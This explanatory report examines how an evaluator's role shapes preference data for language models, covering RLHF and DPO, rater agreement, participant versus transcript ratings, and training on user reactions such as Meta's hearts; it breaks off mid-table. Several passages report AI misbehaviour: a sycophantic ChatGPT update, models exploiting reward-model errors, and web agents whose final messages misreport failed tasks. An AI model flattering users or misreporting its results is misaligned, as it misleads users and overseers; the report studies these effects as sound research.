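# How an evaluator's role shapes preference data about AI outputs

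## Preference data and the people who supply it

Preference data record which AI output an evaluator chose, or how highly the evaluator rated it. Developers of large language models use these data to train a model to produce outputs people like better, and later to decide whether the model is good enough to release. An evaluator is anyone whose judgment is included in the data. Some evaluators asked for the output, some are responsible for it, and some are only paid to judge it. These roles affect what they choose.

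Suppose a shop uses a language model to draft replies to complaints. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, and the model drafts an apology offering a full refund. The customer is the *recipient*, the person the output is for. The manager who has to approve the draft, and will answer for it if head office objects to the refund, is the *supervisor*. The model's developer has also hired a contractor to read the complaint and choose between the draft and another reply. The contractor is a *third-party rater*, someone who neither asked for the output nor answers for it. The three may disagree without any of them being mistaken. The customer may be delighted with the draft, the manager may strike out the refund because the shop's policy requires a photograph first, and the contractor may prefer the other reply because it reads more warmly. *Online vs Offline* (2024), a study of social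 chatbots, draws a similar distinction between first-party ratings, which come from people who took part in the conversation, and third-party ratings, which come from outsiders.

### What a role changes

Evaluators in different roles differ in what they know about the need behind the request, what they stand to gain or lose, what standard they apply, and how much effort they spend.

People often leave out of their chatbot requests details that an evaluator would need to judge the replies. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 3,580 requests from five data sets that researchers use to test language models. About 76% were open-ended, and 18% lacked information that any answer would need. One example is "Is coffee good for you?", where a reply about antioxidants might suit most readers but not one with high blood pressure. The researchers then gave evaluators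 an invented background for each request, written as follow-up questions with answers. Agreement rose by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points among human raters and 3 to 10 among LLM judges (language models that rate outputs in place of people). Evaluators cited style less often as a reason for their choices, and some pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. Because the backgrounds were synthetic, the experiment is better evidence of how much raters were guessing than of what the real askers wanted.

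Raters who don't need the information they are judging tend to imagine someone who does. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues had academics re-grade search results for queries that other judges had graded in 2019. For a query about types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) in cerebral palsy, one judge imagined a patient's sibling who was worried about the future. Another imagined a reader who already knew the medical definitions and wanted only the link between the two conditions, so that judge rejected nearly every document. The two judges' grades agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

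Stakes are harder to study, because people with something to lose usually differ from everyone else in other ways too. The cleanest evidence comes from medicine, not AI. *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves* reports a survey in which researchers randomly told American primary care physicians either to imagine being the patient or to recommend a treatment to one. One treatment gave a better chance of survival but risked unpleasant side effects. In a colon cancer scenario with 242 physicians, 37.8% of those imagining themselves as the patient chose the treatment with the higher death rate, while 24.5% of those advising a patient recommended it. In a bird flu scenario with 698 physicians, the figures were 62.9% and 48.5%. The two groups had the same training and read the same facts. However, the physicians were only imagining these roles,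 and real consequences could widen or shrink the gap.

Judgments can also depend on whether people are asked to apply a standard. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them forum comments and pictures of clothing, meals and dogs. Some workers said only whether certain features were present, such as high sugar in a meal, and the researchers inferred from the answers whether the item broke a rule. Others read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people in each condition judged each of 2,000 items per category. The share finding a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. Those who read the rule were more lenient on average. Telling the first group what setting the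 items were meant for did not remove the difference.

A third-party rater applies a standard that is largely the developer's, because the developer writes the question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives examples of how the question can vary. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" invites raters to imitate the company. Asking what most people would find offensive has them report other people's views. Asking whether the system should be able to produce the output at all gives them something closer to a vote. The customer with the cracked kettle gets no instructions, so she applies whatever standard she likes.

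In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 online workers $3 each for a tutorial and ten comparisons, which required reading at least 3,000 words. The text stayed blurred until the worker's mouse passed over it, so the researchers could track what each worker read. Workers reread something in 54% of comparisons, but returned to the original request in only 26%. They disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses, although reading this way is tiresome and may itself have encouraged skipping. Longer reading times went with lower agreement between workers, probably because they lingered over pairs that were hard to separate, so time spent is a poor measure of care.

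A company cannot directly see how much effort a rater puts into a label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat each label from a hired rater as either a considered choice or a coin toss, and work out how many labels the company must inspect before a bonus scheme makes care worthwhile. The company cannot use such a scheme with ordinary users. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, discuss ChatGPT's practice of occasionally showing a user two answers and asking for a choice. They argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully, and that the company cannot insert test questions because users write the questions. Their remedy is to draw the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If a share p of people prefers the stronger model's answer, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks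 it with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). The company therefore treats users who pick the stronger model about half the time as careless and drops their labels. In its simplest form, the method assumes that attentive users would all favour the stronger model equally often, so a careful user who likes the weaker model's manner could be mistaken for someone clicking at random.

### Role, expertise and demographics

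An expert is an evaluator with training in the subject of the output, and an expert can hold any of the three roles. For example, a customer who is a consumer lawyer might know more about the subject than a manager who has just started. Demographic traits such as age, sex and nationality are separate from both role and expertise, though differences in these traits can be mistaken for differences in knowledge. Judges from outside the United States told Parry and colleagues that they struggled with American topics, and someone who knows the film *Dog Day Afternoon* reads the query "dog day afternoon meaning" differently from someone who doesn't.

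Search-engine researchers separated the effects of role and expertise long before today's chatbots. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared "gold" judges, who were experts and had written the search request themselves, with "silver" judges, who were experts but had not written it, and "bronze" judges, who were neither. Because silver judges differed from gold ones only in not having had the need behind the search, and from bronze ones only in expertise, the researchers could examine each effect separately. Agreement between the groups was low. Scores and rankings of the search systems shifted by small but consistent amounts, enough for the researchers to doubt that bronze judges could replace gold ones.

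Many comparisons lack a group that shares one side's expertise but not its role. When patients and physicians disagree about a drafted message, they differ in medical training as well as role, and very likely in age and income, and they have often answered differently worded questions. Such a study can show that the two groups disagree, but not that role is the reason. The same caution applies to most comparisons between users and hired raters.

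### From a choice to a trained model

The most common kind of preference data is the pairwise comparison: one request, two responses, one choice. People find it much easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out how developers turn these choices into a trained model. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each response a hidden score r and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between scores:

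P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If two outputs have equal scores, output A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged.

A *reward model* supplies the scores. Developers usually take an existing language model and replace the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model until the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made. The reward model can then score responses no person has seen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model under training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training also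 includes a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because otherwise it would learn to produce responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Some of those errors come from the people who made the choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For any set of scores, the best model under the penalised objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score and τ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Rearranging this formula gives the score as τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the response and the starting model's, plus a constant that is the same for every response to that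 request. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores. Developers can therefore put the log-ratios, multiplied by τ, into that formula in place of scores and train the language model on the comparisons in one step.

Both methods normally treat all choices as coming from a single scale of scores. In the kettle example, if 80% of customers prefer the draft with the refund to one without it, the formula puts the refund draft 1.39 points ahead; if only 30% of managers prefer it, the same draft is 0.85 points behind. The data usually include the request, the winner and the loser, but not who chose. One common refinement multiplies the score difference by a number for each evaluator's reliability. This can represent a sloppy rater, but not a manager who agrees with customers about tone and disagrees with them about refunds. Pooling many evaluators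 does not recover a neutral human preference either, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a problem discussed in the section "What happens when labels from different roles are combined".

### Measuring agreement

Two raters who choose by tossing coins will agree on about half of all pairs, so raw agreement overstates how consistent raters are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters each pick A half the time and agree on 70% of items, chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa = (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

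People also change their own preferences when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, but a difference between customers and managers has to be large or consistent to distinguish it from this much variation.

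A comparison between systems can be reliable even when kappa is low. In the re-grading by Parry and colleagues, kappa between the original and the new judges was only 0.11 to 0.19 on a four-grade scale, yet the two sets of grades ranked search systems in nearly the same order. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they reverse, was between 0.88 and 0.90, so about 94 pairs in 100 kept their order. Disagreements about single documents largely cancel over thousands of grades, but only if they are unrelated to which system produced the document, and some systems built on large language models did comparatively worse under the new judges. If supervisors as a group dislike long replies and one model writes long replies, collecting more of their labels will not remove the bias against that model.

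Whether low agreement is a fault depends on what the labels are for. Coyne argues that kappa suits tasks where raters should converge on a fact or on the developer's view. If the aim is to learn what a population prefers, disagreement among raters is part of the finding.

### Where each role enters the life of a model

Third-party raters supply most of the comparisons that developers traditionally use to fit a reward model. Recipients give feedback through the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Training used several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and one update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

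Before releasing a new model, OpenAI ran it on stored test sets and had experienced staff talk to it at length. For major models, people inside and outside the company also tried to provoke harmful behaviour, which the industry calls red teaming. A small share of users then received the new model in a live trial. In April 2025, some expert testers felt that a new version behaved slightly oddly, but the users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

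Supervisors mostly appear after a model's release, in the organisations that use it. When the shop manager deletes the refund and sends the rest, her edit is a preference record if someone keeps it, with her version preferred and the draft rejected. Supervisors also matter to certification, meaning any formal decision that a model is good or safe enough for a use. Examples include OpenAI's launch decision, a hospital's decision to buy a drafting tool, and a regulator's approval. The people making these decisions may read few outputs themselves and rely on test scores, which can rest on the judgment of recipients, supervisors, hired raters or an LLM judge.

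## Rating a conversation one took part in and rating its transcript

Someone who reads a chatbot transcript must guess from the words alone what the user wanted and whether the answer was useful. Developers often rely on readers anyway, because a stored transcript costs little and any number of people can rate it. Several research teams have tested this by having outsiders rate conversations that the participants had already rated. Outsiders' average ratings often separate good chatbots from bad ones much as participants' averages do, but outsiders are much worse at identifying which conversations pleased or disappointed the participant.

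### Early comparisons

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers used four language models for five tasks. In one task, 39 workers corrected a model's one-sentence summaries of news articles, and the model saw each corrected summary before it wrote the next. These workers rated TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3, at 4.20 out of 5 for helpfulness and TextBabbage, a smaller version, at 3.40. They also changed TextDavinci's summaries least, by about 12 words each, compared with 16 for TextBabbage's.

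Eighteen outside workers judged the models' summaries of 100 of the articles. They found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, against 65% of TextDavinci's, and rated TextBabbage slightly higher for relevance. TextBabbage copied much longer stretches of the original, which keeps a summary faithful but evidently did not make it a better draft to edit. However, users rated a tool over ten articles, during which TextDavinci seemed to learn from their corrections, while outsiders rated single summaries. The two groups may therefore have disagreed as much because they were asked different questions as because they had different roles. A similar reversal appeared when 32 users wrote metaphors with the models' help, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

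*Online vs Offline* compares ratings from people who took part in conversations with ratings from outsiders who read the transcripts. Participants acted out 480 emotional situations with each of four chatbots, producing 1,920 conversations, and rated qualities such as empathy and politeness. Three outsiders then answered the same questions about each conversation. For individual conversations, the correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. For whole chatbots it was 0.97, but with only four chatbots to compare. The correlation between the two groups' rankings was only 0.61, which could be due to chance. Outsiders could reliably tell just one chatbot from the rest. Only the participants' ratings depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy.

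Noise in the outsiders' ratings explains part of the weak match. The outsiders barely agreed with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha (read like kappa) ranging from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality. The average of three overall quality ratings has a reliability of about 0.27, so it could hardly correlate above 0.52 with anything. But the outsiders also missed information in the transcripts. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same conversations with detailed instructions, its ratings correlated 0.58 with the participants'.

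The researchers assigned each of these participants an emotion and a situation to play, so the participants had no need of their own, and the chatbots dated from before ChatGPT. A person with a real worry would know more about their situation that an outsider could miss. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which outsiders' labels for a speaker's emotions often differed from what the speaker felt, and it therefore relies on users' own reports of dissatisfaction.

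*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of role, because some of its outside raters were undergraduates at the same university as the participants and followed the same instructions. On overall quality, agreement (alpha) between participants and outside students was 0.28, compared with 0.46 among the outside students themselves. Paid crowdworkers matched the participants about as poorly, with an alpha of 0.23. Yet when using rating scales, all three groups found differences of similar size between the chatbots.

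Fewer than ten outside students took part, despite repeated attempts to recruit more, whereas 46 had signed up to chat and rate. The researchers suspect that talking to a chatbot is more appealing than reading someone else's conversation with one. If so, outsiders and participants may also differ in how attentive they are. The researchers cite a similar pattern from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbot builders. Ratings by Amazon employees and by users ranked 15 chatbots in a similar order, but another team reported low agreement between employees' and users' ratings of conversations.

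### One hundred Alexa conversations

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from people with real tasks. For a year, the researchers' assistant guided American owners of Alexa devices through recipes and home repairs. It invited users to give a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of a conversation, and they gave one in about 5,000 of 30,000 conversations.

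The researchers picked 100 rated conversations, 20 at each rating level, in which the user had mostly spoken and rarely touched the screen. Three annotators read each transcript and rated it on the same scale "from the user's perspective". To measure agreement, the researchers counted ratings of 1 and 2 as negative and the rest as positive.

| Comparison | Same verdict | Kappa | Rank correlation |
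|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another | 80% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Annotators with users | 61% | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The 61% agreement with users is only one percentage point higher than an annotator would have reached by calling every conversation positive, because users had rated 60 of the 100 conversations at 3 or higher.

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the mismatch to stricter standards among the annotators, whose ratings averaged 2.7 against 3.4 for users. The two averages seem to cover different sets of conversations. The sample had 20 conversations at each user rating from 1 to 5, so the users' average for it must be (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/5 = 3.0. The 3.4 matches the users' average for all the rated conversations, which was 3.44. On the conversations the annotators read, their ratings averaged about 0.3 points lower than the users', less than half the reported gap.

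Strictness also cannot explain the low rank correlation, because a reader who rated every conversation half a point lower than the user did would still rank them in the same order. These annotators ranked the conversations differently from the users and largely agreed with one another on the ranking.

Users' ratings mostly clustered around 1 and 5, so the evenly spread sample contained an unusually large share of middling conversations. This may have made the task harder than usual, and annotators might match users better on a random selection. However, real users' transcripts contained little information for readers to use. The users' spoken requests averaged 2.9 words, compared with 12.8 in a data set where crowdworkers acted out similar tasks. Research that relies on people playing a part, as *Online vs Offline* did, may therefore overstate how informative real users' transcripts are.

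### Which qualities a reader can rate

A transcript is better evidence for some qualities than for others. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, 2026) had crowdworkers rate 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. After removing careless workers, they had 117 raters and about five ratings per conversation. Each rater scored 18 qualities from the viewpoint of the person seeking a film.

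The researchers estimated how much of the variation in scores came from real differences between conversations, and how much from raters' habits and chance. For a single rater, the share due to the conversations was 0.30 for accuracy and for satisfaction, but only 0.12 for humanness. Averaging several raters raises these figures. If a share s of the variation comes from the conversations, the average of k raters has a reliability of

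s / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With s = 0.30 and five raters, that is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.14), or about 0.68. With the same number of raters, humanness reaches only about 0.41, and by the same formula it would need around 16 raters to match accuracy. Rapport, at 0.47, was nearly as hard to rate as humanness. A simpler statistic in the paper was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, which the researchers attribute to some raters being harsher than others. A separate measure, based on how raters ordered the conversations, supports the higher figures.

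The 18 scores also contained much less information than 18 independent scores would. Thirteen of the qualities fell into three groups, and the scores within each group rose and fell together. One group combined satisfaction, trust, willingness to use the system and willingness to buy what it recommended. Another combined accuracy, ease of use, usefulness and three related qualities. The groups were also closely linked to each other. Müller and colleagues see this as a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression affects every score. For example, a rater who likes a conversation also scores it higher for trust and transparency, without separate evidence for either.

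Some of the overlap could be real, since a good conversation may be good in several ways at once. The researchers had no ratings from the people who took part in the conversations, so they could not tell how much of it was. Both speakers were also human, so the results may not carry over fully to chats with a model. Still, a developer who pays outsiders to rate trust, usefulness and satisfaction separately may get much the same opinion three times.

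### Judging on behalf of a described user

Telling outsiders who the user is can narrow the gap. The invented user backgrounds in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues made raters agree slightly more often, but three studies from 2026 suggest that a description is a weak substitute for being the user.

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), crowdworkers compared 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system they thought the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. The criteria included how well the system suited the user's way of communicating. Two workers judged each pair and agreed 47% of the time (kappa 0.19). Without ties, agreement rose to 65% and kappa to 0.30.

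In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", the habit of judging a model by informally trying it on one's own work. Six graduate students compared answers to programming tasks on behalf of either a beginner who wanted detailed explanations or an advanced developer who wanted concise, technical answers. On 24 ordinary benchmark tasks, pairs of students preferred the same answer 94% of the time. On eight tasks that an LLM had rewritten in the described user's voice, agreement fell to 40% and kappa to −0.17, slightly worse than chance.

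Eight tasks are too few to establish much, and the 94% is probably too high, because the researchers had removed very long answers and kept only pairs on which at least two LLM judges agreed. The descriptions also made some judgments easy. On the ordinary tasks, students agreed 98% of the time about which answer had the right tone and style for the user, but only 49% of the time about which was clearer. Several students later said that they had skimmed long answers, relied on rules of thumb, and found it hard to tell whether an answer met technical preferences they did not share or fully understand. Itzhak and colleagues point out that real vibe-testing often involves long, personal requests, so outsiders may be least reliable on the material that most resembles actual use.

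*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. An LLM played each user. It was given a personal profile and a full statement of what the user needed, made the request in its own words, and rated the result from 1 to 5. A second copy of the same LLM rated the result as an outsider. Two human annotators rated 990 results from 22 of the tasks, using the profile and the conversation but not the full statement of need.

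The human annotators gave the same rating as the simulated user about 37% of the time. They agreed with the outside LLM judge more often, one in 49% of cases and the other in 58%. But the simulated user's ratings followed actual success more closely. On tasks that involved finding information, they correlated 0.59 with the share of requirements the agent had met, compared with 0.33 for the outside judge's ratings. The simulated user had an advantage because the success score was based on the statement of need it had throughout the conversation. The outside judge had also seen this statement, but it was instructed to go by what the user had said in the conversation. The experiment had no human users, so these results are only tentative evidence about people.

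### Why agreement among outsiders is not enough

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle reads the shop's reply and gives up. She types "ok thanks" and closes the chat, planning to ask her bank to reverse the payment. Three outsiders read the transcript and all mark her as satisfied. They agree because they have read the same two polite words, and a fourth reader would probably agree too. Agreement shows that a transcript leads different readers to the same conclusion, but not that the conclusion is right about something the transcript leaves out.

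In the film study, accuracy was one of the two qualities that raters scored most consistently, even though whether a recommendation is accurate depends on the taste of the person who asked for it. Readers may have agreed because they were responding to the same visible cues, such as an enthusiastic reply.

The Alexa figures give a rough estimate of how far annotators' agreement with each other can exceed their accuracy. If the annotators had been measuring users' satisfaction with only random error, a correlation of 0.70 among themselves would imply a correlation of about √0.70, or 0.84, between each annotator and users' true satisfaction. Their correlation with the users' ratings was 0.24. Either the annotators were consistently measuring something else, or the users' ratings were a very poor measure of their own satisfaction.

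Noise in the users' ratings could account for the whole gap only if satisfaction explained as little as 8% or so of the variation in them, since (0.24/0.84)² is roughly 0.08. The study does not rule out aיfigure so low. Ferreira and colleagues compared the full set of ratings with 39 features of the conversations, such as how far the user got through the task, and found no correlation stronger than 0.26. People may tap a number carelessly at the end of a recipe. Repeat ratings or interviews with the same users would help to separate carelessness from private knowledge, but more outside annotators would not, even if they agreed closely.

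Outsiders often agree less than the Alexa annotators did. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five gave the same label about a quarter of the time. A developer can raise agreement by tightening the instructions or discarding disputed items, but neither step gives the raters new information about the user. Discarding disputed items can also make an automated judge look better than it is. That study's LLM judge matched the most common human label far more often on turns where all five people agreed than on turns where only two did.

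### When participants misjudge the help they received

Participants have private knowledge, but they can still be wrong about whether a model helped them. In another task set by Lee and colleagues, 350 crowdworkers spent half an hour on a crossword and could consult a model. They rated TextDavinci 3.14 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other three models between 1.92 and 2.27. TextDavinci was rated significantly more helpful on all five puzzles, but its users' grids were significantly more accurate on only one, and on another its users did worse.

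TextBabbage came second for helpfulness, but its users filled in only 47% of letters correctly, the lowest share of any group. Lee and colleagues suspect that players mistook fluent, confident answers for good ones. When one player asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage named the United States, which had not qualified.

The simulated users in PersonaCUABench made similar errors. They believed the agent had finished the job in 56% of the 800 cases where it had failed to complete an action on a website. Some of these were not really mistakes, because the user had asked the agent to stop at a draft and the automatic check counted the unsent draft as a failure. The researchers separated out 205 cases in which the agent fell short without such a request. Among these, users thought the job was done 55% of the time when the agent's final message misreported the outcome, and 41% of the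 time when it was accurate. Such errors are more serious when developers use ratings or clicks as training data, because training can then reward a model for sounding successful.

Outsiders are a good safeguard when the transcript contains all the relevant evidence. For example, any reader can see from the transcript whether a chatbot contradicts itself, and one with no attachment to the conversation may notice sooner. The 2023 comparison of students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers recommends outsiders for the more objective measures, but mainly because outside groups agreed best with one another on those measures, and that evidence has the weakness already described. Whether the rater has relevant training also matters, as the section "Experts and non-experts judging the same outputs" explains.

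An outsider's opinion would have corrected little in the crossword and web tasks. The solution grid exposed the crossword players' mistakes, but an outsider without it would have read the same confident answers. In the web tasks, the outside LLM judge rated a successful action above a failed one 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated users did so 62% of the time before seeing what had changed on the website and 76% afterward, although part of that gain came from marking down drafts they had requested. In the 205 cases where they had not requested a draft, the share of simulated users who thought the job was done fell from 46% to 27% after they saw the site.

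## What users reward when their feedback trains a model

Users know what they wanted from an answer, and their reactions cost a company very little to collect. OpenAI and Meta have used such reactions to train chatbots. However, few users react, their reactions are hard to predict from the text, and part of what users reward is agreement and cheerfulness.

### Signals a product can record

A product can ask for feedback directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a heart, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. It can also record what users do next. For example, a customer whose kettle arrived cracked may ignore the buttons under an unhelpful reply and type her complaint again.

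In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University counted six signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a widely used Chinese assistant. One sign was use of the dislike button. They used simple rules to find the other five and had an LLM check the matches.

| Sign of dissatisfaction | How the researchers recognised it | Number found |
|---|---|---|
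| Repeat | The user sends almost the same request again | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | The user sends a reworded version of the request | 4,773 |
| Skim | The next message comes too soon for the user to have read the reply | 756 |
| Complaint | The message contains typical phrases of complaint | 199 |
| Dismissal | The message contains typical phrases of dismissal | 187 |
| Dislike | The user presses the dislike button | 65 |

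Users pressed the dislike button about once in every 600 conversations and repeated a request about 160 times as often. But the more common signals are harder to interpret. Someone may repeat a request because the first answer was useless, or because they enjoyed the first poem and want another. Hong and colleagues note that sharing is also ambiguous, because people share both answers they like and answers they want to complain about.

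In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 software developers at Google used a coding assistant over nine weeks and pressed a thumbs button for only 0.6% of turns. An LLM that classified their follow-up messages detected a positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns. After the researchers removed pasted error messages, which the LLM tended to misclassify as frustration, its labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time.

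About seven in eight of the feelings it detected were negative. Satisfied developers mostly moved on to the next task without comment, so follow-up messages reveal much more about what annoys people than about what helps them. Nam and colleagues also point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake.

### Predicting likes and dislikes

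A company that wants to train on such sparse feedback needs a reward model that can predict it for new replies. Hong and colleagues tested how predictable the feedback is using 2,000 replies. Half had received positive feedback and half negative, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers tried 26 language models as judges without training them for the task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time. All 26 rated replies too favourably. Claude recognised 89.1% of the well-received replies but only 61.5% of the badly received ones. DeepSeek V3 rated nearly everything favourably and recognised 11.6% of the bad replies.

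The researchers then trained a reward model on about 17,000 other replies that users had explicitly rated. The reward model was right 77.2% of the time, less than two percentage points better than Claude, but its errors were more balanced. It recognised 82.1% of the good replies and 72.4% of the bad ones. A company looking for failures would probably care more about the 11-point gain over Claude on bad replies than about the overall score.

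Three call-centre workers with more than three years' experience also tried the task on 50 replies each and were right 66%, 68% and 74% of the time. With so few replies, each figure could easily be off by 12 or 13 points, so the workers were not clearly worse than the models. Five LLM judges were about 4.5 points more accurate on average when told to work out who the user probably was before judging the reply.

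An LLM also sorted the badly received replies by their apparent fault, and people checked the categories. The most common fault was wordiness (34.3%), followed by unfinished tasks (24.8%), while factual errors made up 11.0%. Users may have met more long-winded answers than false ones, or they may have failed to notice the false ones. Either way, training a model on their dislikes would push it more towards brevity than towards accuracy.

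UXBench also uses the trained reward model to score new answers. Hong and colleagues took 4,900 requests where the original answer had drawn negative feedback, had language models answer them again, and counted how many of the new answers the reward model rated as good. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 57.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 30.8%. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, it rated 78.3% of its own answers as good, compared with 41.5% of Gemini's. The researchers interpret this as LLM judges favouring their own model family, and see it as a reason to prefer a judge trained on real feedback.

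That argument would be stronger if the original users had seen the new answers. Five human evaluators compared 30 pairs of answers in each of three settings. In one setting, the researchers deliberately paired answers that the reward model had rated good with answers it had rated bad, and the evaluators preferred the good one 83.3% of the time. If a single evaluator had picked 25 of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. The evaluators were also outsiders, so the check shows that the reward model's ratings match hired raters' preferences on clear cases. It does not test whether users would have liked the answers, and the rankings depend on a reward model that misclassifies real feedback nearly a quarter of the time.

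### Keeping only attentive users' choices

A choice between two answers tells a company more than a lone dislike, because it shows what the user would have preferred. The method that Cai and Li propose for screening out careless users, introduced in the first section, relies on these choices alone, without examining the requests or the answers. It has four steps:

1. The company answers each request with two models, one stronger than the other, and records which answer the user picks.
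2. It estimates how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model.
3. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, and uses each person's choices to work out how attentive that person probably is. It then revises the guess to fit these results, and repeats the process until the numbers settle. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation.
4. It keeps the choices of users who are very likely to exceed a chosen level of attentiveness, and trains the model on those.

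Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model 74% of the time, careless users choose at random, and the two types are equally common. If someone picks the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons, the odds are about 400 to 1 that they are attentive. If they pick it 26 times, the odds are about 245 to 1 that they are careless. If they pick it 32 times, the odds are only about 2 to 1 that they are attentive, and the company would need more choices to be confident. If the models were closer in quality and attentive users picked the stronger one only 60% of the time, 50 comparisons would not be enough to distinguish many of them from careless users.

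The users' choices don't determine the figure in step 2. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive, if that model gives the better answer 60% of the time. Or they might be paying attention only a fifth of the time, if it always gives the better answer. The formula from the first section gives 0.6 in both cases: 0.5 + 1 × (0.6 − 0.5) and 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5).

Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to decide how often the stronger model's output should be preferred. The company would then judge users' attentiveness against that standard, so the method still depends on third-party raters.

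The main version of the method applies that same standard to every user, so it can mistake a careful user who prefers the weaker model for a careless one. If many customers prefer the weaker model's warmth, the company will discard their choices, and the remaining data will overstate how much customers agree with its experts. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their requests into account, which would help if people with similar requests also had similar tastes.

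Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, and used an existing reward model to represent an attentive person's taste. They trained one model on everyone's choices and another on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points, but made no difference when both answers came from the same model. All the simulated users had the same taste, so the tests could not show how filtering affects attentive people who disagree with the experts.

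Filtering also cannot distinguish wise choices from merely careful ones. If the stronger model is also more flattering, a user who always picks the flattering answer will appear highly attentive.

### Training on hearts

Meta ran the clearest published experiment on what happens when user reactions become a training target. Users of its Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether people came back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like a chatbot probably both leave hearts and return, so this does not show that earning more hearts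 would make users stay.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. But nobody had trained those versions to score well on the reward model, so they had not learned to exploit its mistakes.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight the heart score received. The other two rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from reward models trained on hired annotators' choices. In a live trial, each version answered at least a million requests.

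| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

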